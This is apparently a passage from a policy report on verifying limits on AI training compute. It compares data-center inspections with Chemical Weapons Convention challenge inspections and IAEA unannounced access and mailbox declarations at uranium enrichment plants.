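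The top row is the most reliable because it needs only two copies of a 91-billion-parameter model, which is not far from what Lidin and colleagues did in practice. An agreement that sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP can't safely ignore clusters of 16 H100s. The bottom rows are much less certain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. Even if the extrapolation is right, raising spending from $441 million to $3.8 billion less than doubles the equivalent computation. Small hidden clusters are therefore an expensive way to compete at the frontier, although they can break a low limit cheaply.

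Rahman proposes counting memory as well as computing power. Fifty A100s stay below the draft treaty's limit on computing power but hold 4,000 GB of fast memory, about three times the 1,280 GB in 16 H100s. Requiring registration of clusters with more than 1,280 GB would raise the cost of training a 10²⁵ FLOP model by roughly half. The developer would also need about five times as many clusters to reach the same model quality, and more staff who might report the training run.

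### Visiting linked sites at the same time

Suppose a run occupies four equal sites and the operator can free up a fifth. If inspectors visit one site at a time, the operator can move that site's quarter of the run to the fifth site and lose almost no training time. If inspectors occupy all five sites on the same day, the run stops for that day. Rahman recommends coordinated inspections because the newer training methods can tolerate the loss of individual sites.

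Inspectors would need to know which sites are linked, have the right to enter them all at once, and send a team to each. The visits must overlap, because if one team leaves before another arrives, the operator can move the run between the two sites in five minutes over a 400 Gbps link. This is feasible for a few large sites, but the number of sites could grow. Rahman cites an Epoch AI scenario with 23 large data centers joined by 4,800 km of fiber, which would require 23 teams. Simultaneous visits also fail if one site is undeclared. In the example above, a hidden fifth site would let the run continue at a quarter of its speed.

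### Freezing outgoing data

Some missile treaties banned movement at a site once notice of an inspection arrived, and an AI agreement could freeze outgoing data in the same way. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth to make model weights harder to steal. The parties would have to install equipment on every external link beforehand, and the inspectorate would need a way to confirm that the freeze took effect.

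A total freeze would also cut off customers, so the parties would probably want to exempt ordinary traffic. The bandwidth allowed for that traffic could be enough to move the run. Based on Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures, a group of 72 GPUs answering text requests needs about 1.4 megabytes per second. A site with 98,000 GPUs would need about 2 gigabytes per second, enough to send a 14 TB checkpoint in two hours. Inspectors would have to check what the traffic contained, and researchers have proposed network taps for this purpose.

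A freeze also comes too late if the operator has been copying checkpoints to the second site throughout the run, because the operator then loses less than an hour of work. A 14 TB checkpoint also fits on one large drive, which someone could carry out of the building. A freeze would work best against an operator who had made no preparations and had only a slow network link.

### Counting spare capacity

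A run can move only if there are chips to receive it. If inspectors knew how many chips an operator had and what each was running, they could look for a site that suddenly became busy when another received notice of an inspection. This requires usage records from every site, including those inspectors aren't visiting. Counting idle chips isn't enough, because an operator can free busy ones by interrupting customer services or smaller experiments.

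The count could also miss enough chips for a large training run. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that intelligence agencies have historically estimated hidden assets such as tanks and warheads with a median error of 15 percent. It suggests that chips will be easier to count than missiles, but that it would still be hard to tell whether China had moved 5 percent of its computing power to secret sites. It puts Google's total in late 2025 at roughly 3 million H100 equivalents. Five percent of that is 150,000 H100 equivalents, more than the 98,000 GPUs in Meta's largest test.

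### Tracking chips instead of buildings

These problems strengthen the case for tracking chips from the factory, which Scher and Thiergart prefer. A run can leave a building within minutes and can spread over many small ones, but it always needs chips, and spreading it out takes more of them. Rahman estimates that a 10²⁵ FLOP run spread over sites linked at 0.1 Gbps costs about three times as much as one in a single cluster. A registry that covers most chips would therefore leave a violator short of chips.

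The registry would record who owns each chip and every sale, move and disposal. Future chips could also confirm their location by answering coded messages from servers at known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training* puts the speed of light in fiber at about 208,000 km per second, so each millisecond of unexplained delay in a round trip adds about 100 km of uncertainty. The method is precise enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not to distinguish between Google's neighboring sites in Iowa.

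Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states, which can smuggle or manufacture chips. Current hardware doesn't have these location checks, and many chips already in use can't be upgraded to support them. A violator could combine those older chips with newer ones in the same run. A registry also can't detect a run that moves between two registered sites, because the chips stay where they are. Inspectors would still need to visit, but the registry would give them a more complete list of sites to inspect at the same time.

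## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A registry of chips doesn't help much when one government suspects a building that another never declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections in this situation. Any member can demand an inspection of any place under another member's control, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty has banned chemical weapons since 1997 and has 193 member states, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. Gade, a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls challenge inspections the most significant aspect of the treaty (Gade, 2013), but no member is known to have used them.

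The rules for challenge inspections are in Article IX of the Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and in Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The US government's Chemical Weapons Convention website reproduces both.

### From "anytime, anywhere" to a managed delay

The original proposal was much stricter than the final convention. In April 1984 US Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have let inspectors into suspect sites on 24 hours' notice, an approach that became known as "anytime, anywhere" inspection. The Soviet Union had long resisted intrusive inspections but accepted mandatory challenge inspections in August 1987.

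American defense and intelligence agencies then had to prepare for foreign inspectors at sites that held secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. In 1991 the United States, joined by Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed giving the host country more time and more control over access. China and several developing countries also wanted safeguards because they feared stronger states would use inspections to spy on or harass them.

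The final treaty, which opened for signature in 1993, reflects both positions. Paragraph 8 of Article IX lets a member have an inspection conducted "anywhere without delay". But paragraph 39 of Part X allows the host to take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site.

### Making and blocking a request

Whenever possible, members should first try to settle doubts by questioning the accused state, which has ten days to answer (Article IX, paragraphs 2 and 4). If the doubt remains 60 days after a member submits a request to the Executive Council, the 41-member body that oversees the treaty between annual conferences, that member may ask for a special session of all members (paragraph 7). A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP could finish well before then. But a member can demand a challenge inspection without completing these steps.

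The accusing state sends its request to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time (Article IX, paragraph 13). The request identifies the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion (Part X, paragraph 4). The Director-General acknowledges it within an hour (paragraph 5). The accusing state can give the exact location later, as long as the host receives it at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due at the point of entry (paragraph 6).

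A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Three-quarters of all members (31 of 41) must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision (Article IX, paragraph 17). Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of that treaty's council approve it. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would have no neutral members to block or approve an inspection.

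Involving the Council could also give the accused state early warning, because that state may be a member. Sudan (2025) pointed out that it held a seat on the Council when the United States accused it of using chemical weapons. A government in that position would learn from the request that it was the target, possibly before it knew which site inspectors wanted to see.

The treaty's penalty for abusing challenge inspections is mild. Members must not make unfounded requests (Article IX, paragraph 9), and after each inspection the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one (paragraph 22). If so, the Council considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost (paragraph 23). Article IX names no other specific penalty.

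### Hour by hour

Most deadlines in Part X run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport. The times below are the latest the rules allow, except the 12 hours' notice, which is a minimum.

| Hour | What happens | Paragraphs of Part X |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | The host receives the request and the location | 6, 10, 11 |
| 0 | Inspectors arrive in the country and present their mandate | 12 |
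| +12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 23 |
| +24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another; inspectors reach the perimeter of a declared site | 14 to 16, 19 |
| +36 | Inspectors reach the perimeter of any other site and begin monitoring exits | 14, 18, 19, 25 |
| +108 | The host lets inspectors inside | 39 |
| +192 | The inspection ends, 84 hours after access, unless the host agrees to extend it | 57 |

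The longest warning time at an undeclared site, from formal notice to access, is therefore

12 + 108 = 120 hours

At a declared chemical plant, inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and the briefing there may last no more than three (paragraphs 15 and 43). The longest warning time is

12 + 24 + 3 = 39 hours

At facilities that a state has declared as places for developing chemical weapons, managed access must instead begin within 12 hours of the inspectors arriving at the perimeter.

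Much of the delay at an undeclared site comes from negotiating the perimeter. The accuser draws a perimeter at least 10 meters outside any building (paragraph 8). The host may propose a different one, but it must include the entire requested area (paragraph 17). The host can therefore keep inspectors farther away but can't exclude a building from the request. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors arrive at the site, the host's perimeter becomes final (paragraph 21). The inspectors may use location-finding equipment to check that the host has taken them to the right place (paragraph 22).

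Inspectors can begin some work while the negotiation continues. They may use monitoring instruments and take wipes and samples of air, soil and liquid waste in a band up to 50 meters wide around the perimeter (paragraphs 35 to 37). They record traffic at the exits and may inspect departing vehicles, although the host can limit how much they see (paragraphs 26 and 29). They may not search people or departing personal cars (paragraph 30).

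Before the inspectors reach the perimeter, the host country monitors the site's exits itself, using traffic logs, photographs or video (paragraph 24). It doesn't have to start until 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country. Even with the minimum notice of 12 hours, vehicles can leave unrecorded for up to 24 hours after the host is notified.

The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office (paragraph 60). The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection and may ask the OPCW to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due within 30 days (paragraph 61). It must include an assessment of how far the host cooperated and whether the inspectors had enough access to do their job (paragraph 59), so a host that obstructs them risks an unfavorable report.

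### Notice for routine inspections

Routine inspections of chemical plants can come with just as much warning. Under Part VII of the Verification Annex, the OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice before it arrives at a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals, which have limited commercial uses and are mostly ingredients for chemical weapons. The notice is at least 120 hours for plants that handle Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in large quantities, and for most other chemical plants (Parts VIII and IX).

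Five days' notice weakens an inspection less at a chemical plant than at a data center, because reactors, pipes and storage tanks are hard to replace in that time and a plant that made a banned chemical may be hard to clean completely. Nuclear inspectors can enter enrichment plants on much shorter notice.

### Managed access, measure by measure

The host may limit inspectors' access once they are inside the site. Paragraph 48 of Part X gives a non-exhaustive list of seven measures that a host may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Some of these measures would suit a data center, but others would hide what the inspectors had come to see.

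| Measure in paragraph 48 | Possible effect in a data center |
|---|---|
| (a) Remove sensitive papers from offices | Removes the written history of a run |
| (b) Shroud displays, stores and equipment | Hides the network cabling |
| (c) Shroud computers and electronic systems | Hides the AI chips |
| (d) Log off computers and turn off devices that display data | Hides the list of running jobs and the power readings |
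| (e) Limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present | Suggests a yes-or-no test for large training runs |
| (f) Let inspectors choose a set number of buildings, or of areas inside one, at random | Lets inspectors choose server racks at random |
| (g) In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to some areas | Lets one inspector read sensitive logs |

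A host that denies full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way (paragraph 42). It must also try to show that anything it has covered has no part in the suspected violation (paragraph 49), for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway (paragraph 50). It may not use these protections to conceal a violation (paragraph 41).

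Clause (d) makes sense at a chemical plant, where a computer may hold secrets unrelated to the inspection, but in a data center the computers are the suspected equipment. Logging off an administrator doesn't normally stop a training job, which runs without anyone at a keyboard, so the clause would let an operator hide a run without pausing it. Its reference to devices that display data could also cover power meters and the screens that list running jobs.

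An inspector could object that the clause protects only unrelated information. The operator would reply, often truthfully, that the same screens also show customers' data and valuable model designs. An AI agreement would need nearly the opposite rule, requiring the operator to keep its logs, job records and meters running and unaltered from the moment of notice. It could still protect secrets as clause (e) does. A chemical inspector can learn whether a sample contains a nerve agent without learning a company's recipes. An AI inspector might likewise learn whether any job had used more than a set number of chip-hours without seeing the model's weights or code, though the reliability of the result would depend on the records.

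Random selection under clause (f) works well when a violation is spread over many machines. Suppose a forbidden run used 5 percent of the servers at a large site and left a recognizable trace on each. If inspectors examined *n* servers at random, their chance of finding at least one trace would be about

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 59 servers, the chance is 95 percent. At half an hour each, a single team could check them in about 30 hours, well within the 84-hour limit. Choosing among buildings is much less effective when the evidence is concentrated in one of them. If a site had ten buildings and the inspectors could enter three, they would have a 70 percent chance of missing the building with the evidence.

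### Practice inspections and the Syrian record

British officials tested managed access by holding practice challenge inspections at their own military sites in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They mainly wanted to know whether a state could admit inspectors without losing unrelated secrets, and concluded that in most cases it could. The trials supported the compromise in the treaty, but they are weaker evidence about whether inspectors would catch a guilty host that spends five days removing evidence.

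The OPCW trains its inspectors for hosts that try to remove evidence. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) describes an exercise in Slovakia in May 2025, in which 13 inspectors worked through complex scenarios with real chemical agents. Trainers evaluated how they surveyed the scene, took samples and recorded who had handled each one. The OPCW planned to use the lessons to improve its procedures, but it didn't report how often inspectors found evidence after a host had tried to remove it. The exercise shows that inspectors practice the necessary skills, but not how well those skills work at a site the host has prepared.

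Syria is a real-world test of whether inspectors can detect concealment, although the inspections there were not challenge inspections. The country joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons program. OPCW staff found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration and spent years trying to resolve them with Bashar al-Assad's government, which fell in December 2024. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), former Syrian weapons experts have since provided further evidence that the old government did not declare the whole program. Working with the new authorities, OPCW teams visited eight undeclared locations possibly linked to the program and took 15 samples at three of them.

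While the old government was in power, inspectors learned that the declaration was incomplete but could not establish the full extent of the program. They made much more progress once the host cooperated and its former experts could talk. A data center's staff might be just as important to inspectors, because the engineers who worked on a paused run will still remember it.

### Why no state has asked

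In July 2025 the OPCW reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use, the treaty's related procedure for suspected attacks, since the Convention entered into force. The OPCW explained that negotiators had designed these procedures for a different security and political environment. Members now ask for other kinds of missions, which the organization has conducted in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere.

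The Sudanese case suggests that there had still been no challenge inspection by late 2026. In April 2025, the United States determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. Two months later, Mauritania's *Note Verbale* (2025) asked the Executive Council to help clarify the matter under Article IX. The OPCW told The National (2026) that several countries had formally asked Sudan for clarification by September 2026. In November, allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) still described calls for clarification and investigation but did not mention a challenge inspection.

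Washington has used other kinds of pressure. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the United States imposed further sanctions in July 2026 and called on Sudan to give the OPCW "unhindered, transparent access". A challenge request would have legally required Sudan to provide access, although Sudan could have limited what inspectors saw under the convention's managed access rules. Sudan's own committee reported finding no evidence of chemical weapons, and the government said Washington had ignored an offer to send American experts. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National the OPCW cannot act without a mandate from its members.

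States also passed up earlier opportunities to request a challenge inspection. The New Arab's *Sudan* reports that Amnesty International twice urged member states to seek clarification about alleged chemical attacks in Darfur and to request an inspection if Sudan did not provide it. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after a chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, instead of launching airstrikes. In the Convention's early years, some officials and analysts warned that the procedure would lose its credibility if nobody used it.

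Part of the explanation is probably that accusing another state is politically risky. The accuser must identify itself and give the information behind the charge, which may expose an intelligence source. The accused state may retaliate with its own request. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence, even if it had five days to remove the evidence.

An example shows how misleading that claim could be. Suppose a government is 90 percent sure of a violation, and that inspectors would find proof 30 percent of the time if the accused were guilty and never if it were innocent. After a visit that finds nothing, the probability of guilt is

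(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.86

The visit has barely changed the evidence, but it may have badly damaged the accuser's public case. If inspectors looked only for a running computation that the operator was certain to have stopped, the probability would stay at 90 percent, and the accuser would have taken the political risk without learning anything. A state considering a challenge to a data center would therefore want to know in advance that some other evidence would survive. Under some AI proposals, certain events would trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to make an accusation.

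Practical obstacles add to the delay. The OPCW reported that, as of May 2025, 51 members had not designated points of entry for inspectors and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. A quarter of members had neither offered the two-year visas that the treaty requires nor waived the need for them. Any of these gaps could hold up inspectors for hours, even if the host intended to comply.

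More recently, the OPCW has also run short of money. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that in November it lacked a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because of missing American payments. Its Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. A state's legal right to an inspection within days is of little use if the OPCW can't afford to send a team. Paragraph 3 of Part X allows for such problems by letting a state ask, before it submits a request, whether the OPCW can act on it immediately.

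### The chemical clock and a training run

Even the 39 hours at a declared plant would be ample for stopping a run and sending its checkpoint elsewhere. To move 14 TB in the full 120 hours, a site needs a connection of only

1.12 × 10¹⁴ bits / 432,000 seconds = 0.26 Gbps

Inspectors watching the gates would not see data leaving by cable. They also could not stop an employee from carrying it out on a hard drive, because they may not search people or personal cars. For exit monitoring to cover data, an AI agreement would have to require recording traffic on the site's network links from the moment of notice of the inspection.

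Vehicle monitoring would still help protect hardware evidence, because gate records could show that servers had left by truck. But an AI agreement should start those records at the time of notice, since a day is long enough to remove a smaller but important set of machines, such as the storage servers that hold a run's logs.

Inspectors at the perimeter could also make a pause longer. If the agreement let them use infrared cameras, they could see how hard the cooling system was working while the host was still negotiating over access. An operator who wanted the site to look idle would have to stop the run by the time they arrived, which could be as early as 48 hours after notice. The run would then stay stopped for up to 72 hours of negotiation and 84 hours of inspection, a total of 6.5 days. Prolonging the negotiation would therefore delay the training further, and running permitted work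 on the chips in the meantime would not make up the lost time.

The biggest difference between chemical weapons and AI training is how long the evidence lasts. In June 1992, nearly four years after an attack on the Iraqi Kurdish village of Birjinni, investigators collected soil from the bomb craters, and a British government laboratory found breakdown products of the nerve agent sarin in it. A delay of 108 hours is tolerable when evidence lasts that long, but a computation that stops leaves nothing comparable in the air or soil around the building.

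Chlorine is a closer parallel to a training run because it has many lawful uses, including water treatment, and disperses quickly in the open air. Former OPCW officials who examined the allegations against Sudan interviewed eight witnesses and found their accounts credible, but gaps in the evidence kept them from firmly concluding that anyone had used chemical weapons, allAfrica reports. They pointed to possible evidence in a refinery clinic's medical records, if these had survived, and in physical remnants of the attack. Williams highlighted photographs of gas canisters that appeared to have been adapted as munitions, because making such a device would break the treaty even if nobody had used it.

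An AI inspectorate could rely on the same kinds of evidence: witnesses, records the operator failed to destroy, and equipment built for a forbidden purpose. The equipment would be weaker evidence if the agreement permitted some large training runs. If the agreement banned certain hardware configurations outright, as the Convention bans chlorine bombs, inspectors could establish a violation from the hardware alone, and the 108-hour delay would matter much less.

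## Unannounced access to uranium enrichment plants

Chemical inspectors can often tolerate a delay of days because their evidence lasts. The problem at uranium enrichment plants is closer to the one at a data center. A plant that lawfully makes reactor fuel could switch to making weapons material and then switch back, so the IAEA has to reach the machinery before the operator can restore it. In the early 1980s, the countries that owned the technology agreed to let inspectors in within two hours.

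### From reactor fuel to weapons material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Fuel for most power reactors contains up to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium contains around 90 percent. A centrifuge plant raises the share of uranium-235 by spinning a uranium gas so that the heavier uranium-238 moves toward the centrifuge wall. A single centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so operators connect many in stages to form a cascade.

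Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium goes into raising the share of uranium-235 to the first few percent. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. A plant has to remove about 860 of the uranium-238 atoms to reach 5 percent, but only about 132 more to reach 90 percent. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) calculates that making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5 tonnes of separative work (the industry's measure of enrichment effort) starting from natural uranium, but only 1.2 tonnes starting from 5 percent fuel.

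The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium. A fuel plant runs many cascades of centrifuges side by side, all doing the same job. Its operator could connect some of the cascades in series, so that the product of one feeds the next. This takes new pipework and new points for feeding gas in and drawing it off. Or the operator could leave the pipes alone and pass the product through the plant again. Goldston and colleagues studied a plant large enough to fuel about 30 big reactors. By converting an eighth of it, the operator could make about 12 bombs' worth of material a month.

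Such a conversion leaves physical traces. Inspectors can see new pipes. Cutting into an old pipe releases some of the gas, which reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride and particles containing uranium. Once the plant is making highly enriched uranium, particles of it may also settle on surfaces.

### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

The cascade hall is the most useful part of the plant to inspect, but it also holds the owner's most valuable secrets. In an interview in the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former IAEA official recalls that the Dutch plant at Almelo refused to let inspectors in. Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disputes of this kind had held up a common approach for more than a decade.

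In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands) began negotiating a solution with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. They considered ways to keep inspectors out of the hall altogether. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) compared 290 combinations of instruments, locations and working arrangements for an American plant and reduced them to ten candidate strategies. One relied on radiation monitors on the roof, and another had plant employees carry sealed instruments around the hall for the inspectors.

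The talks nearly broke down. Walker found that by late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch government would make its own deal for Almelo. But the project ended in early 1983 with an agreement on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (1984) presents this as the best solution for commercial plants.

*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) summarizes the terms of access to enrichment plants. Operators agreed to let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours, either during a scheduled inspection or unannounced on a random date. At plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the parties expected 4 to 12 visits a year to the cascade halls and another 12 to 15 to the rest of the plant, where inspectors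 check the uranium going in and out.

Inside the hall, inspectors look for extra valves, unexplained pipes and new places to withdraw gas. They can measure enrichment with radiation detectors, and since 1996 the IAEA has also collected environmental samples.

Operators protect their secrets mainly by controlling where inspectors walk. IAEA guidance for plant designers suggests fixed routes that hide the centrifuge technology but leave the relevant pipes in view. It allows curtains and covers only where restricting access is not enough. Sensitive design documents can stay at the plant under both IAEA and government seals. These measures work because inspectors can check what they need to from the pipework without learning how the centrifuges are built.

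### Why two hours?

It is unclear how the negotiators settled on two hours. Walker found little literature on their discussions, and Boyer and colleagues give the figure without deriving it from the time an operator would need to undo a conversion. Gordon and colleagues listed the delay before access among the factors that determine how often inspectors need to visit, so the American experts understood that delay weakens an inspection.

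Whatever its origin, the two-hour figure makes engineering sense. It is long enough to arrange escorts and cover a few sensitive items, but probably far too short to remove new pipework, reconnect the old cascades and clean up. Goldston and colleagues expect the pipework for a conversion to take considerably longer than the gas needs to settle at its new enrichment level, but they don't estimate how long.

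Two hours may be enough time for an operator to remove other evidence, such as by disconnecting an undeclared cylinder of uranium and wheeling it away before the inspectors reach the hall. Boyer and colleagues therefore proposed cameras that the IAEA could switch on when it announced an inspection, to record anything the operator removed in the meantime.

Quick access also doesn't help if inspectors come on the wrong day. Suppose inspectors make 12 random visits a year, and a conversion, including the production and the cleanup, leaves visible evidence for 25 days. The chance that at least one visit falls within that period is

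1 − (1 − 25/365)¹² = 0.57

If the evidence lasts only five days, the chance falls to 15 percent. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) concludes that unannounced visits can detect weapons-grade production only if making a bomb's worth takes about 20 to 30 days, which is likely only at small plants. For large plants, it recommends instruments that work without an inspector present.

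Goldston and colleagues point out that an operator could also falsely tell the IAEA that part of a plant was offline for maintenance while it changed the pipes. If real maintenance were frequent, inspectors could not investigate every case. Inspectors at data centers would have the same problem, since large training runs stop several times a day for ordinary reasons.

### Mailbox declarations

The 1983 agreement left a gap. An operator could bring in uranium missing from its records, enrich it to 5 percent without changing the cascades, and send it to a secret plant for the remaining quarter of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The IAEA later responded with random inspections and a "mailbox" for the operator's records, an idea that researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory had proposed in 1984. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2006 that fuel-fabrication plants, which turn enriched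 uranium into reactor fuel, had used mailboxes for about two decades.

The procedure works as follows:

1. The operator records each item of nuclear material in a secure computer, usually within a day of receiving it or finishing it. For a cylinder, the entry includes its weight and enrichment.
2. The operator can't withdraw or change an entry after filing it.
3. The operator keeps the item on site for a fixed holding time.
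4. Inspectors arrive on a random date, open the mailbox and choose items to check.
5. They weigh and measure those items and compare the results with the entries.

When the operator files an entry, it doesn't know whether inspectors will come while the cylinder is still there. By the time it finds out, it can no longer correct a false entry, and a missing cylinder would itself be a violation.

Suppose an operator has secretly emptied a cylinder but records it as full. The holding time is 20 days, inspectors make ten random visits a year, and on each visit they have a 70 percent chance of checking any given cylinder. The chance that they catch the false entry is

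1 − (1 − 20/365 × 0.7)¹⁰ = 0.32

If the operator could ship the cylinder after one day, the chance would be only 2 percent. But one cylinder is not quite enough to reach the IAEA's threshold for low-enriched uranium, which is 75 kg of uranium-235. A product cylinder in the 2010 study's model plants holds about 69 kg, so the operator would need to falsify two. If it did so months apart, the chance of catching at least one would be

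1 − 0.68² = 0.54

This is slightly above the IAEA's 50 percent goal for such a diversion.

Inspectors can visit less often if the operator holds material for longer. Boyer and colleagues worked out four ways to reach the 50 percent goal at a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year.

| Random visits per year | Holding time |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days |
| 10 | 20 days |
| 14 | 14 days |
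| 18 | 11 days |

In every row, the number of visits times the number of days is about 200. The paper favored 10 to 14 visits, because longer holding times burden operators and more frequent visits burden the IAEA.

They also considered uranium that the operator never declares in the mailbox. An operator secretly using a fifth of the plant's capacity would need 19 days to enrich 75 kg of uranium-235, and undeclared cylinders would be present throughout. Inspectors would need 13 random visits a year for a 50 percent chance of arriving during those 19 days. A trial at the Gronau plant in Germany showed that the mailbox approach was practical, according to *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010).

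### Replacing held cylinders with live data

Georges Besse II, a very large plant in southern France, has since gone further. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes its system. Scales weigh every cylinder connected to the process, and a server in the inspectors' custody receives the readings every ten minutes. Software checks that the uranium going in matches the uranium coming out, so an undeclared cylinder would cause a mismatch.

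Since November 2020, the IAEA has used this data in place of scheduled monthly inspections, and the operator no longer has to hold cylinders for those inspections. The change cut the person-days the IAEA spends on inspection by 60 percent. Unannounced visits continue, partly because inspectors have to confirm that the data is genuine.

The parties limited how often the server received readings, because more detailed data could reveal the operator's commercial information or how its centrifuges perform. A one-way link keeps malicious software on the inspectors' side from reaching the plant's controls. An AI developer would probably want similar protections before it sent records from a training cluster to an inspectorate.

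### Notice under the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol, which supplements a country's basic inspection agreement, gives the IAEA the right to "complementary access" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site. The model text dates from 1997.

The shorter notice period makes it harder for an operator to prepare the rooms it expects inspectors to visit and hide evidence in the building next door. The 24-hour period gives the operator more time, but inspectors can then look for uranium particles, which are hard to remove completely in a day. Iran's delays later showed what a host might attempt with even more time.

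Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021*, as reproduced by droit-bilingue.ch, also requires operators to let inspectors in within two hours when an inspection is unannounced.

### Notice must be shorter than restoration time

These cases suggest that the operator's total warning time before an inspection, including the notice period, must be shorter than the time the operator needs to restore an innocent appearance. The restoration time depends on the kind of evidence, so a notice period that works for one kind can fail for another in the same building.

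| Evidence | Time needed to remove it | Is two hours' notice short enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pipework in a cascade hall | Probably much longer than two hours | Yes |
| Undeclared cylinder connected to the plant | Possibly less than two hours | Only with cameras |
| Uranium particles on surfaces | Hard to remove completely | Yes |
| Pretraining run at a well-equipped data center | One to four minutes | No |
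| Reinforcement learning run on a less capable system | Up to about an hour | No |
| Thousands of servers and their cables | More than two hours | Yes |
| Logs that the operator can still edit | Probably minutes | No |
| Records already filed with the inspectorate | The operator can't remove them | Yes |

The two-hour rule fails for a training run because the operator can hide the run without rebuilding anything. Permitted and forbidden jobs can use the same chips and cables, so the operator only has to stop one program and start another.

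The two-hour rule would still be useful for inspecting hardware. It also weakens the objection that data centers are too sensitive for quick inspections, since centrifuge designs are closely guarded secrets as well, and their owners accepted the rule more than 40 years ago.

### A mailbox for a data center

Mailbox declarations suit data centers better because they don't depend on catching the run in progress. An operator could file a record of each job's chips, start and end times, and purpose, along with a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint and log. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals almost nothing about its contents. The operator would then have to keep the files themselves for a fixed period, as a fuel plant keeps its cylinders.

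Consider a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP that takes 29 days on 10,000 chips, with the operator filing false records of it every day. If it must keep each day's files for 30 days, inspectors can find false records for 59 days after the run begins. With ten random visits a year, the chance that at least one falls within that period is

1 − (1 − 59/365)¹⁰ = 0.83

If inspectors had only a 50 percent chance of recognizing the deception on each visit, their overall chance of catching it would be 57 percent. Stopping the run when notice arrives doesn't change either figure, because the operator has already filed the earlier records. The operator could delete the files, but inspectors would know from the mailbox that files were missing.

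The operator would have to file reports often, because if it reported only once a day and learned of a visit at noon, it could still invent an innocent account of that morning. Hourly reports would leave at most an hour of activity open to revision, and automatic reports every ten minutes, like those at Georges Besse II, would leave even less.

Holding files is also much easier than holding uranium. Keeping one 14 TB checkpoint a day for 30 days takes 420 TB, which fits on 28 of the 15 TB drives that DeepSeek uses. Keeping every checkpoint over the same period from a run that saves every 33 minutes would take about 18,000 TB, so the parties would probably keep only a sample. The inspectorate would have to choose which checkpoints to keep, preferably without telling the operator in advance.

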